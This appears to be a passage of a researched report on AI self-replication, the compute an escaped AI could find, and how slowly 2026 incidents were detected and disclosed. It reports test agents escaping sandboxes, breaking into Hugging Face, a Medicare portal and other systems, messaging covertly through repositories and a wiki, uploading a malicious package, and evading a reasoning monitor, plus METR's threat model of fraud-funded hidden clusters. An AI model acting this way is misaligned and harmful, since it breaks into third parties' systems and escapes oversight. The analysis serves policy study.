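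The researchers made the machines easy targets. Each had one simple, deliberate weakness, no defensive software, a suitable accelerator and enough disk space. The agent had to discover the weakness, but the researchers told it which machine to attack. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is finding vulnerable servers with suitable accelerators, which they did not test. The security expert Jamieson O'Reilly compared the test environment to "soft jelly" in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. He thought the results might look much less frightening in a company with even moderate monitoring.

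O'Reilly also pointed out that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for each new copy would attract attention. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, AI consultant Jeff Watkins doubted that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could currently spread this way, because it needs so many resources. An agent could try to hide the transfer by slowing it down, but at 100 megabits per second, sending the 119 gigabytes of weights for Qwen3.5-122B would take 2 hours 39 minutes. In some runs, the agents instead had the new machine download the weights from Hugging Face, a public website for AI models. This works only for models whose weights are public.

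### The estimate of 13,000 copies

Palisade Research also published a simulator of how such copies might spread. It combines the measured times and success rates and lets each copy make more copies. In the scenario reported by The Decoder, Claude Opus produces 13,000 copies within twelve hours.

A short calculation gives almost the same number. Air and colleagues put the time per copy at 30 to 60 minutes. If every copy tried to make another every 45 minutes and succeeded 81% of the time, as Claude Opus 4.6 did, the number of copies would grow by a factor of 1.81 each round. Twelve hours allow 16 rounds, so the number would grow by a factor of 1.81^16, or about 13,300.

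The number of copies depends heavily on the success rate. The same calculation gives about 100 copies after twelve hours with the 33% that Qwen3.6-27B achieved, and 16 with the 19% of Qwen3.5-122B. Opus could not copy its own weights in the experiment because Anthropic keeps them on its servers, so the researchers had it install Qwen3.5-122B instead. Those copies would then have continued replicating at Qwen's much lower success rate. To reach 13,000 copies, an agent as capable as Opus 4.6 would need access to its own weights and enough hardware to run them on every machine it entered.

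The simulator also assumes an unlimited supply of machines as vulnerable as those in the test. Copies would actually compete for a limited number of suitable servers, spend time searching for them and fail more often once the easiest targets were gone. Defenders would remove some copies and repair the weaknesses that had let them in. All of this would slow growth, so Palisade Research presents the 13,000 as an upper limit. That limit applies to models that need a server with powerful accelerators. Smaller models might spread through household devices instead. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, expect the number of such copies to take days to double.

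## How much computing capacity would a relocated AI system find?

A relocated AI system could probably find one free server with eight accelerators in most rich countries. Only a large cloud company could easily supply a thousand at short notice, and a hundred thousand would need more power than almost any site in the world has. Limited computing capacity would therefore constrain large systems much more than small ones, and how much that constraint matters depends largely on what a small system can do.

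### Who has the accelerators

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, estimated that the world's AI chips at the end of 2025 had the combined computing capacity of more than 15 million H100s. The H100 is an NVIDIA accelerator from 2022, and the company's newer B200 has a little over twice its capacity.

A few large companies own much of this stock. In early 2025 NVIDIA attributed about half of its data-center revenue to large cloud providers, and Google and Amazon also use chips of their own design. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) uses public information on 500 large AI systems from 2019 to March 2025. Companies' share of the systems' total performance doubled from 40% to 80% over that period, while the share held by governments and universities fell. The United States hosted about 75% of the total and China 15%. The American share may be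 too high, because the data cover only 10 to 20% of the world's capacity and Chinese owners publish little. Richardson and colleagues cite an estimate of 54%.

Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that the vast majority of AI chips, weighted by performance, are in relatively few large data centers. He expects more chips to end up elsewhere unless governments step in. Some would be hard to count, such as smuggled chips with no sales records, chips in military data centers, and stockpiles that states might build if they expected a ban on advanced AI.

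The rough estimate given earlier is that American authorities could reach about three quarters of the world's computing capacity, because of either where it is or who operates it. If that also holds for AI chips, the remaining quarter is equivalent to almost four million H100s. Much of that quarter is in China. Other governments could act against most of the rest, but the United States would have to ask them.

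### Tax havens and places with power

A country can become a tax haven with a company register, some lawyers and a law that suits foreigners, none of which requires much electricity. Demand on Grand Cayman, the largest of the Cayman Islands, peaks at well under 200 megawatts, and a single large AI site can use more than that. Several bigger financial centers do have many data centers, so tax havens and places with computing capacity partly overlap.

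| Place | For companies and money | For AI workloads |
|---|---|---|
| Cayman Islands, Bermuda, Channel Islands | Low or no tax on many foreign-owned companies | Power for small sites only |
| Ireland | Low-tax base for multinationals | Data centers used 22% of metered electricity in 2024; the grid near Dublin is short of capacity |
| Singapore | International banking center | Over 1.4 gigawatts of data centers; the government paused new approvals from 2019 to 2022 |
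| United Arab Emirates | Low taxes and a growing financial center | Developers plan a campus of 5 gigawatts |
| United States | Largest gap in the automatic exchange of bank data | More AI capacity than any other country |
| China | Strict limits on moving money abroad | Second-largest AI capacity, mostly beyond American control |

During Singapore's pause, many developers turned to Johor, just across the border in Malaysia. They chose a country that would let them build, much as firms choose one with low taxes. But the shift took years because every building needed land, equipment and a grid connection.

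A small country that wanted to become a haven for AI would also depend on foreign suppliers and their governments, whereas the Cayman Islands never needed another state's permission to register a company. The Emirati campus, which its developers announced in May 2025, relies on American chips that need an export license. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed the Emirati company G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of NVIDIA's GB300 accelerators, enough for about 4,400 servers with eight accelerators each. An export license gives the supplier's government most of its power before delivery, because chips already in the host country will keep working until they break or become obsolete, even if that country later refuses to cooperate.

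### Free capacity and new sites

Nobody publishes a count of the accelerators free to rent at a given moment, and the closest public figures are for data-center space. The property firm CBRE found that only 1.6% of data-center capacity in the main North American markets was vacant in the first half of 2025, a record low. Customers had already leased about three quarters of the capacity under construction. Vacant space also can't run a relocated workload until somebody installs accelerators in it.

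Cloud companies keep some machines for short-term customers. Amazon's cloud service, for example, has offered reservations of up to 64 servers at a time, when they are available. Smaller companies rent out single servers, and some barely check who the customer is. If 1% of the world's AI capacity were idle, it would equal 150,000 H100s, or almost 19,000 servers. These would belong to many owners in many countries, and a customer who needed them all would have to find and rent them a few at a time.

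New capacity takes much longer. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) puts the time to build a data center at two to three years, and new transmission lines in rich countries at four to eight. Waiting times for transformers and cables had doubled in three years, and the agency thought about a fifth of planned data-center projects were at risk of delay. In Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers, the utility Dominion Energy warned in 2024 that a large new site might wait up to seven years for a connection.

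Some operators have avoided most of these delays. In 2024 Elon Musk's xAI installed 100,000 accelerators in a former factory in Memphis in 122 days, by its own account, and doubled the number in another 92. It used an existing building and brought in gas turbines instead of waiting for the grid to supply all the power.

AI hardware can therefore sometimes be installed faster than institutions act. States took about two to three years to turn the agreed minimum tax into law, after taking more than two decades to reach the agreement. xAI filled its factory in 122 days, less than half the time the EU took to appoint an envoy against sanctions evasion. That is still much longer than the few hours in which the US government got Anthropic's models switched off. A project of this size also needs a site, suppliers and a great deal of fuel or electricity, so a government that wants to stop it has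 months to find out about it.

### One server, a thousand and a hundred thousand

NVIDIA lists a maximum power of about 14.3 kilowatts for its DGX B200, a server with eight B200 accelerators. The power figures in the table are this maximum times the number of servers, plus an assumed 20% for cooling and other equipment. Efficient sites need less than 20% extra.

| Servers | Accelerators | Power of the servers | Power with cooling | Share of world AI capacity at the end of 2025 |
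|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 14.3 kilowatts | 17 kilowatts | About 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 8,000 | 14.3 megawatts | 17 megawatts | 0.12% |
| 100,000 | 800,000 | 1.43 gigawatts | 1.7 gigawatts | 12% |

One server uses about as much electricity as a dozen American homes. Thousands of places could supply that much power, including commercial data centers, universities and company server rooms. Many have no suitable accelerators today, but somebody could deliver a server by truck.

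A thousand servers need 17 megawatts, an ordinary amount for a commercial data center. Hundreds of sites probably have that much power, but far fewer have 8,000 modern accelerators, and those are usually in use. A customer reserving them through Amazon would need 16 reservations of the largest size. A big cloud or AI company could make room much faster by stopping its own less important work. Such a company might therefore have several dozen sites that could take the workload at short notice, while an outside customer might find almost none. These are guesses, since owners don't publish how busy their machines are.

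No single site could take 100,000 servers, with their 800,000 accelerators, at short notice. The largest system in the data Pilz and colleagues collected was xAI's in Memphis, which had a quarter of that number, 200,000 accelerators, and used about 300 megawatts in March 2025. Companies have since worked on sites of a gigawatt or more, but they build them for their own models and don't leave them unused. An owner of many sites could spread the workload over a hundred of them, because copies that answer separate requests don't have to be in the same place. Only a handful of companies have that many accelerators, and every large government knows which companies they are.

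A single server can run many copies of a model at once. It keeps the weights in memory only once and works on many texts at the same time, with a separate KV cache for each. Every text can belong to a different agent with its own task, so each agent acts as a separate copy. Eight B200s have about 1,440 gigabytes of memory. The weights of DeepSeek-V4 Pro take up 865 of them, which leaves 575. If each agent's cache needs 10 gigabytes, the server has room for 57 agents:

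(1,440 − 865) / 10 = 57.5

By the same calculation, 1,000 servers could run 57,000 agents, and 100,000 servers could run 5.7 million. The real number could be several times higher or lower, because a cache grows with the length of the text and the software needs some memory too. The agents share the accelerators, so adding agents slows each one down.

An authority that found 999 of the thousand servers would have stopped almost all of the work. That might be enough if the agents were only running a fraud. But if the remaining 57 agents could break into other computers or pay for new ones, the authority would have to keep looking.

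### Training a model and running it

Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, according to Barnett, but a cluster of only a few GPUs can then run it. The shortage of large sites therefore limits who can create such a model much more than it limits who can use one that has escaped.

Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concludes that governments should prevent anyone from training dangerous models. He analyzes a proposed international agreement that would ban training above a set amount of computation. States would move all larger groups of AI chips into monitored data centers and ensure that new chips went only there. People could still use existing models. If somebody did train a dangerous model, the authorities would also have to watch every small cluster that could run it, which he thinks might be prohibitively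 difficult. Deleting the model might not reassure other states, because they could not reliably check that every copy was gone.

The few dozen agents that a dangerous model could run on a single server might be enough for fraud or for breaking into computers, but they would be a small workforce for designing a weapon or competing with an AI company. Barnett is particularly worried about models that can do AI research, since they might find better methods without a large training run.

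He also describes one way hardware could remain a constraint. Models can often solve harder problems if they work on them for longer, which takes more computing power. If a model becomes dangerous only with a great deal of this extra computing power, it may need a large cluster that is already monitored. But he adds that the sharp difference between training and running a model is a feature of current methods, and later methods may blur it.

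Better methods also reduce the hardware needed for training. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power required for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. Going from 100,000 GPUs to a single server with eight is a reduction by a factor of 12,500. If the yearly factor r stayed constant, this would take

years = log(12,500) / log(r)

The result is 8.6 years for a factor of 3 and 2.3 years for a factor of 60. These are not forecasts, since nobody knows whether progress can continue that far. But the protection provided by the scarcity of large sites could last for most of a decade or for only a couple of years.

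### Hidden clusters

In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), METR, an organization that tests the abilities of AI systems, found no decisive barrier that would stop AI agents outside human control from obtaining enough hardware to do the work of thousands or even millions of people.

In METR's scenario, AI agents would pay for their hardware through crime. If they captured 5% of the market for fraud with fake business emails, they would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. They could use shell companies to get past basic identity checks, or buy gaming GPUs in shops. METR estimated that gaming GPUs made up about 10% of the computing power available for running models. The agents could then divide their hardware among many small clusters. After talking to experts, METR concluded that competent agents could probably hide most of these clusters from the authorities.

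An H100 cost roughly $30,000 at the time, so $300 million would have bought about 10,000, slightly more than in the thousand-server case above, with nothing left for servers, buildings or electricity. An operation of that size would be large for a criminal enterprise but small for an AI company.

Clusters can also share a model too large for any one of them. The first cluster does the first part of the calculation for a token and passes the result to the next, and so on. In a very large model, that result might consist of about 32,000 numbers of one byte each. A connection of 8 gigabits per second carries a billion bytes per second, enough to pass on the results for about 30,000 tokens. Each answer would still be slow, because every token has to go through all the clusters in turn, but total output could stay high if the clusters worked on many texts at once. Ordinary connections between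 data centers are fast enough for this, but home and small-office connections are often much slower.

Some of METR's assumptions look stronger than they did in 2024. Air and colleagues have shown agents setting up working copies of themselves, though on deliberately weak machines. Anyone can download large models such as Kimi K3, so an agent that runs on one doesn't need stolen weights.

Gaming GPUs have become less useful for the largest models. A card with 32 gigabytes of memory, among the largest amounts sold to gamers, holds only about a fiftieth of Kimi K3's weights. Gaming GPUs' share of the world's computing power has probably also shrunk, because sales of data-center chips have grown much faster. They can still run smaller models. A model with 27 billion parameters stored at 4 bits each takes up about 14 gigabytes and fits on one card.

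The claim that most clusters could stay hidden rests on expert judgment about a system that did not exist. A larger operation leaves more traces because every new cluster involves purchases, electricity bills and perhaps human helpers who could talk to the police. Agents could run each cluster separately so that discovering one would not expose the others, but they would lose some of the benefits of scale, such as sharing a large model.

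Governments could also make it harder for the agents to buy new chips. Barnett thinks it is considerably easier to track the production of AI chips than to find those already sold, because a small number of factories make almost all the best ones. If governments did this, the agents would have to keep using old hardware in their hidden clusters while legitimate companies bought newer machines. The agents would fall further behind their opponents every year, but the police might still not find them.

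### AI on household devices

In October 2026, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman studied much weaker hardware, running Google's model Gemma 4 26B-A4B on 15 off-brand Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. That is about 34,000 tokens a day (0.39 × 86,400), or roughly 25,000 English words.

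The model is fast for its size because it uses only 3.8 billion of its 25.2 billion parameters for each token. Jetson AI Lab's *Gemma 4 26B-A4B* lists a speed of 43.2 tokens per second on a single NVIDIA AGX Thor, a computer board for robots. That is about 110 times as fast as the 15 TV boxes.

Anthropic estimated that, at the speed of the boxes, Gemma would need 71 to 150 hours to set up its software on a new device, and Qwen3.5-9B, a smaller model with 9 billion parameters, would need 28 to 51 hours. Ordinary malware can start working within seconds on the kind of device its author expected. Unlike such malware, an AI model can work out how to use an unfamiliar device. In a separate test, Qwen3.5-9B got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware, including Apple computers, a PC with a gaming GPU and an AMD data-center accelerator.

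Another experiment tested whether models could spread through a network of eight simulated Android devices in Google's cloud. The researchers simplified the test by removing some security steps, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with 744 billion parameters, reached all eight devices in four of its five trials and seven in the other. No other open-weight model in the test completed the sequence without GLM-5.2's help.

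But GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each device instead of copying itself. GLM-5.2's weights take up more than a terabyte, and the TV boxes in the other experiment had 4 gigabytes of memory each, which is a lot for such cheap devices. Just holding the weights would take at least 250 boxes. The models that could spread reliably were too large for the devices, and the ones that might fit made mistakes when they had to complete all the steps in order.

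Zhou and Freeman expect models with up to 30 billion parameters to reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. They measure that rate with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many general tests. A small model could match GLM-5.2 on the index and still fail more often at a long series of technical steps, so the date is uncertain even if the trend continues. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates AI models, said in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that he would have expected to start worrying in the summer of 2027.

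Even more capable small models would have very little computing power on household devices. Anthropic considered a network as large as Kimwolf, a botnet that infected more than two million devices. With 15 devices for each copy, the network could run about 133,000 copies of Gemma, but their combined output would equal that of only about 40 H100s, which five rented servers could match. Tom's Hardware calculates that one agent would need about 6,300 years to set up two million devices, even at the fastest estimated speed of 28 hours per device. Many agents would share that work, so it could finish far sooner.

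The comparison with H100s could underestimate such a network. The network might include faster devices than TV boxes, and some devices could take part without holding any weights. Conventional programs could also do most of the routine work, with the model used only when something unexpected happened. According to Otago Daily Times' *Anthropic warns AI models may soon self-replicate*, Anthropic suggested that the models might break into data centers and gain much more computing power. They would then need to find vulnerable servers with suitable accelerators, a problem that using household devices was supposed to avoid.

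A botnet can also do great damage with almost no computing power. In 2016 the Mirai botnet, made up of routers, cameras and similar devices, disrupted Amazon, PayPal and other major websites without any AI. Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech, who co-wrote a study of Mirai, told Engadget that AI would change who does the work of building botnets and how much it costs, but not what botnets can do. Mirai already ran on many kinds of devices, though people had to adapt it to each new type of chip. Bailey accepted that AI could automate this adaptation but did not think Anthropic had demonstrated it convincingly.

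Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw more than a hint of "vendor exaggeration" in Anthropic's account. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thought the scenario was worth considering after months of incidents with AI agents, but told the Otago Daily Times that nobody yet knew how likely it was. Zhou and Freeman worry most that such a network, like the peer-to-peer botnet Sality, would have no central point to shut off.

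Bailey also objected to calling the TV-box system self-replicating like a worm, because one copy of the model runs across several devices. A copy with no spare devices holding the same parts of the model stops as soon as one of its 15 boxes goes offline, and owners may switch their TV boxes off every night.

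## How long does it take to notice and report an AI system acting across borders?

In 2026, AI companies disclosed break-ins by their own agents, the main ones of which had taken them between about a week and eight months to notice. Once the companies knew, they could cut the agents off within hours, but one victim was not told for another month. The agents were working on tests and research tasks, and none was moving abroad to escape a state. Still, the dates of these incidents show how long people took to react when an AI system entered computers without permission.

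### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. The agents in the test were not supposed to have internet access, but they could download software packages from an internal store called Artifactory. On 8 July some of them used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, according to OpenAI's technical report. They guessed that Hugging Face, a public website for AI models, might hold the answers to their test. On 11 July an agent ran its first command on a Hugging Face server. In under 13 hours, agents went from controlling part of one machine to having administrator access on several groups of servers.

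Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. On 16 July the company announced the intrusion and said it had notified law enforcement, but it still didn't know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked the company whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

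OpenAI discovered its own role through a different lead. On 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by agents that were attacking OpenAI's internal systems. While investigating, staff found login credentials for Hugging Face among files the agents had stored on an outside platform. They contacted Hugging Face on 20 July and learned that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server. The two companies combined their evidence and identified the attacker the same day. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

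OpenAI had several warnings before the attack. In late May an internal team saw an agent using Artifactory as a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, two weeks before the first command on a Hugging Face server, the monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to the same kind of test, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July another alert led them to an administrator-level break-in. They took Artifactory offline that day, fixed the flaws they knew of and resumed testing on 7 July. On 8 July agents reached the internet again through a different flaw.

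The monitoring tools worked at least twice before anything happened to Hugging Face, but people then failed to understand what the alerts meant. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders who handled the July incident did not realize agents had been exchanging messages, although its own staff had seen this in May.

Most of this chronology comes from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published an independent analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). That period includes the attack but not the earlier warnings or the discovery on 19 July, so the analysis provides little evidence about response time.

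### The Australian Medicare portal

The clearest case of an agent crossing a national border took much longer to come to light. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then turned to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which is responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance program. The agent broke into the portal at about 4 to 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian eastern time, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament. It retrieved internal file names and aggregate statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records.

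OpenAI's security team searched the records of billions of agent runs and had documented the break-in by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. It emailed Services Australia at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, Australian time, 83 days after the break-in. The often-quoted figure of 84 days is one day too high because it counts from the US date of the break-in, 18 June, to the Australian date of the email.

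The company therefore knew for at least 29 days before it told the victim. Its spokesperson attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave a parliamentary committee much the same reason in October. He also said the company had learned it was better to inform people even when it had only partial information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

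OpenAI had sent the email to a public address for reporting security flaws. Nobody at Services Australia noticed it for about 35 hours, until a daily check of the inbox on Friday afternoon. The security team started to verify the flaw on Monday and confirmed it on Tuesday, 15 September. At 5:26 p.m. that day, the agency told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency. Services Australia took the portal offline at 6 p.m., more than five and a half days after OpenAI's warning.

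The minister's advisers then learned of the incident on 17 September, and the prime minister's office on 19 September. The agency had rated the incident as low in impact, which probably made it seem less urgent. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it at a press conference in New York on 24 September, Australian time, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

OpenAI had offered a briefing and supporting evidence, so getting information from the company was comparatively easy. Australia needed no court order, and the deadlines for cross-border evidence requests did not matter. Even so, on 17 September officials scheduled a call with OpenAI's security team in San Francisco for 22 September, although they spoke to others at the company sooner. The published chronology records no contact with the US government in the nine days after the email. The delays were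 between the company and an agency, and then within the Australian government.

### Anthropic's test incidents

After OpenAI's announcement of 21 July, Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 records of what its models had written and done in security tests. It found that three models had broken into three organizations' systems, and announced this on 30 July. The earliest incident dated from April, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*.

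A misunderstanding between Anthropic and the testing company Irregular had left the tests connected to the internet, although the models were told they had no access. Unlike OpenAI's agents, the models had not broken out of a closed environment. One model attacked a real company because the company had the same name as the fictional target. In August, OpenAI reported that one of its models had exploited a real website after a very similar mistake in tests run by Irregular (Willison, 2026, *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*).

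The first review missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic came across them in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An automated filter picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed these. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

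In one of the earlier three, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. The package was online for about an hour, during which 15 outside systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get into the company's database. The package was gone long before Anthropic learned that its model had uploaded it.

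### Which stage took longest

The intervals in brackets in the table are the times since the act. Anthropic has given only the month for some dates, so those intervals are ranges.

| Incident | Act | Company knows | Victim told | Public told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July (9 days) | 20 July (9 days) | 21 July (10 days) |
| OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August (54 days) | 10 September (83 days) | 24 September (97 days) |
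| Earliest of Anthropic's first three incidents | April | Late July (about 3 to 4 months) | By 30 July, if Anthropic could reach the organization | 30 July (3 to 4 months) |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 incident | January | August (6 to 8 months) | By the time of disclosure | September (7 to 8 months) |

Detection took longer than any other stage in every row of the table. In the Medicare case, detection took at least about half of the 97 days, the wait before OpenAI's email took 30% or more, and the Australian government's own handling took 14%. At Hugging Face, eight of the ten days passed before the alert that led OpenAI to discover the attack, and attribution then took about a day.

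The long intervals also reflect when the companies started looking. Anthropic began its review because of the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI discovered the Medicare break-in during a review it began after the same attack. Anthropic's January incident probably took longer to find than the June break-in mainly because it happened earlier. If the Hugging Face attack had come three months later, all the other intervals might have been about three months longer.

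Victims rarely noticed anything themselves. Hugging Face did, but the two organizations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not. Kwon agreed that the Medicare break-in might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email. A state that relied on victims' reports would have learned of only one of these four incidents.

In other cases the company knew but chose not to tell anyone. OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring and used it to communicate. OpenAI confirmed this only in September, after Reuters reported it. According to Fortune (2026), unnamed employees said they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees. According to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, the company said it had not disclosed the episode because it was not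 a security incident and resembled behavior OpenAI had already reported.

The rules did not clearly require disclosure either. OpenAI had signed an EU code of practice that set deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but a wiki full of messages from agents is not clearly one or the other, as The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out.

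On 16 September OpenAI introduced a procedure for deciding what to disclose and published six earlier incidents, the oldest from October 2025, eleven months before. Staff can report suspected cases, and senior safety and alignment leaders decide which to investigate, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. An official in the Australian minister's office, citing news reports, noted that OpenAI aimed to publish cases that were ready within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Twelve business days from 12 August would have been 28 August, almost four weeks before Australians heard about the Medicare break-in. But the deadline starts only after the company finds a case, so it could not have shortened the first 54 days.

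### What the companies did within hours

OpenAI acted quickly once it understood what was happening. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created, disabled 311 Artifactory repositories the agents had used to exchange messages, and shut down six groups of programs the agents had started. Later that day, the company blocked the test from running and initially cut off all outgoing network access from the research environment.

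Stopping every copy took longer. On 23 July OpenAI staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind most of the attack. On 29 July they found and stopped one more version, which had been receiving little traffic. OpenAI owned the computers and had the authority to switch them off, but it still needed nine days to find the last publicly known copy.

Containment was fast but came too late to interrupt any of the break-ins in the table. Anthropic's test runs took about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so the company would have had to notice within a day or so to stop most of them. Anthropic's internal research model stopped its own attack once it identified the cloud account as a real company's, but it usually continued when Anthropic reran the episode from various points.

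The companies have since put more resources into monitoring. OpenAI told the Australian committee that it had informed more than 100 organizations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. It was using about 7,000 GPUs, costing over $500,000 a day, to search about 50 petabytes of data (50 million gigabytes). Its review covers tests going back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

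Anthropic tested whether its new monitors would have caught the incidents. The monitors that block actions while a model is working caught them reliably. Another kind, which reads the model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

### Parliaments and courts

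Kwon appeared before an Australian parliamentary committee on 6 October, only 12 days after the public announcement of the Medicare case, and apologized. The government set up a taskforce to review its handling of such incidents and to consider whether anyone had broken the law. The government is also considering a duty to report security incidents involving AI, which OpenAI said it would welcome.

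California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena later that month. On 16 November, 118 days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, he sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court. He alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about their safety, which he says makes the company a public nuisance and violates the state's Unfair Competition Law. Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the conduct, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He is also seeking civil penalties, according to Lecher's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026).

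California, which is suing OpenAI, says the company admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing", more than it had disclosed publicly (NPR, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). The state also says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about these incidents and has responded to subpoenas with little more than blog posts, other public information and redacted messages (The Vanguard USA, *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*). No court has tested these claims. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general and that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. If the state's account is right, even a government with subpoena power over a company in its own territory can spend months trying to find out what happened.

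Courts did not cause the delays in the table, since both companies could legally stop their own agents at any time. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites the California case to argue that courts answer questions about AI agents slowly and only in retrospect. It proposes registering every agent to a legally responsible person and having software check the agent's permissions before each act. Registration would have helped in these cases only if the checks had blocked the break-ins or alerted someone, and the agents at OpenAI had worked around technical barriers of roughly this kind.

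### Incidents missing from the table

An incident enters the table only after somebody finds it. A break-in from September 2026 that takes eight months to discover will not appear until May 2027. The recent incidents on record are therefore mostly those found quickly, and an average of their intervals would be too short. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* that outside researchers have already found traces of OpenAI's agents on at least 12 further websites. More than 100 organizations have been informed, so the four incidents here are a small and probably unrepresentative sample.

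These incidents were unusually hard to notice, partly because the companies had turned off safeguards to measure what the models could do. OpenAI says the protections on its commercial models would have identified the Hugging Face attack as unsafe, and Anthropic says its monitors for released models would have caught most of its own cases. Both companies are judging their own products, but a customer's agent would probably have met more obstacles than these test agents did.

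In other ways, detection was easier than it would be after an escape. The models ran on the companies' own systems or those of a testing partner, so the companies could search stored records months later. Anthropic found no attempt by its models to hide their actions. A copy running on hijacked machines abroad would not send its records to the company that trained it, and investigators might have no OpenAI server name to trace.

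## What does a delayed response cost with firms, and with AI systems?

A state can lose very little even if enforcement against a firm takes many years. Ireland collected about €14 billion from Apple for tax years going back to 2003, although the courts settled the case only in September 2024. With an AI system, a delay of a few weeks could be far more harmful if copies of the system multiplied in that time or it did irreparable damage.

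### Apple's tax in Ireland

In 1991 and 2007 the Irish tax authority approved the way two Irish-registered Apple companies calculated their taxable profits. One of them, Apple Sales International, sold Apple products in Europe, the Middle East, Africa and India. It assigned most of its profits to a "head office" that had no employees, premises or home country, so no country taxed those profits. In 2011 the company made about €16 billion in profit and paid less than €10 million in Irish tax, according to the European Commission's *State aid* (2016).

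The Commission enforces the EU's limits on government subsidies. On 30 August 2016 it decided that Ireland had given Apple illegal state aid, meaning a subsidy that puts one company ahead of its competitors, and ordered Ireland to collect the unpaid tax. The order could go back only ten years from the Commission's first inquiry in 2013. It therefore covered the tax years 2003 to 2014, but not whatever Apple had saved between 1991 and 2002.

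Ireland and Apple both appealed. EU rules required Ireland to collect the money during the appeals, so Apple paid it into an escrow fund that neither side could spend until the case ended. The last payment arrived in September 2018, according to the Department of Finance's *Minister Donohoe confirms the recovery of the alleged State Aid from Apple*. In 2020 a lower EU court annulled the Commission's decision. But the EU's highest court confirmed the Commission's decision on 10 September 2024, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Tax rulings* (2024).

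*Winding up of the Ireland Apple escrow fund*, by Ireland's Comptroller and Auditor General, accounts for the money in the fund. Apple paid in €14.285 billion, including €1.154 billion in interest. The fund released €455 million for taxes that Apple owed other countries on the same profits. Its investments gained €456 million, and it cost €42 million to run. That left €14.244 billion for Ireland (€12.677 billion in tax and a remainder of €1.567 billion) by the time the fund closed on 13 May 2025.

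Once Apple had paid, six more years of litigation hardly reduced what Ireland received. But the delay before it paid benefited Apple. The company paid no fine, because EU state aid rules don't provide for one, and the interest came to less than 9% of the tax. Its competitors received no compensation for the years in which Apple had paid less tax than they did.

### Denmark's losses

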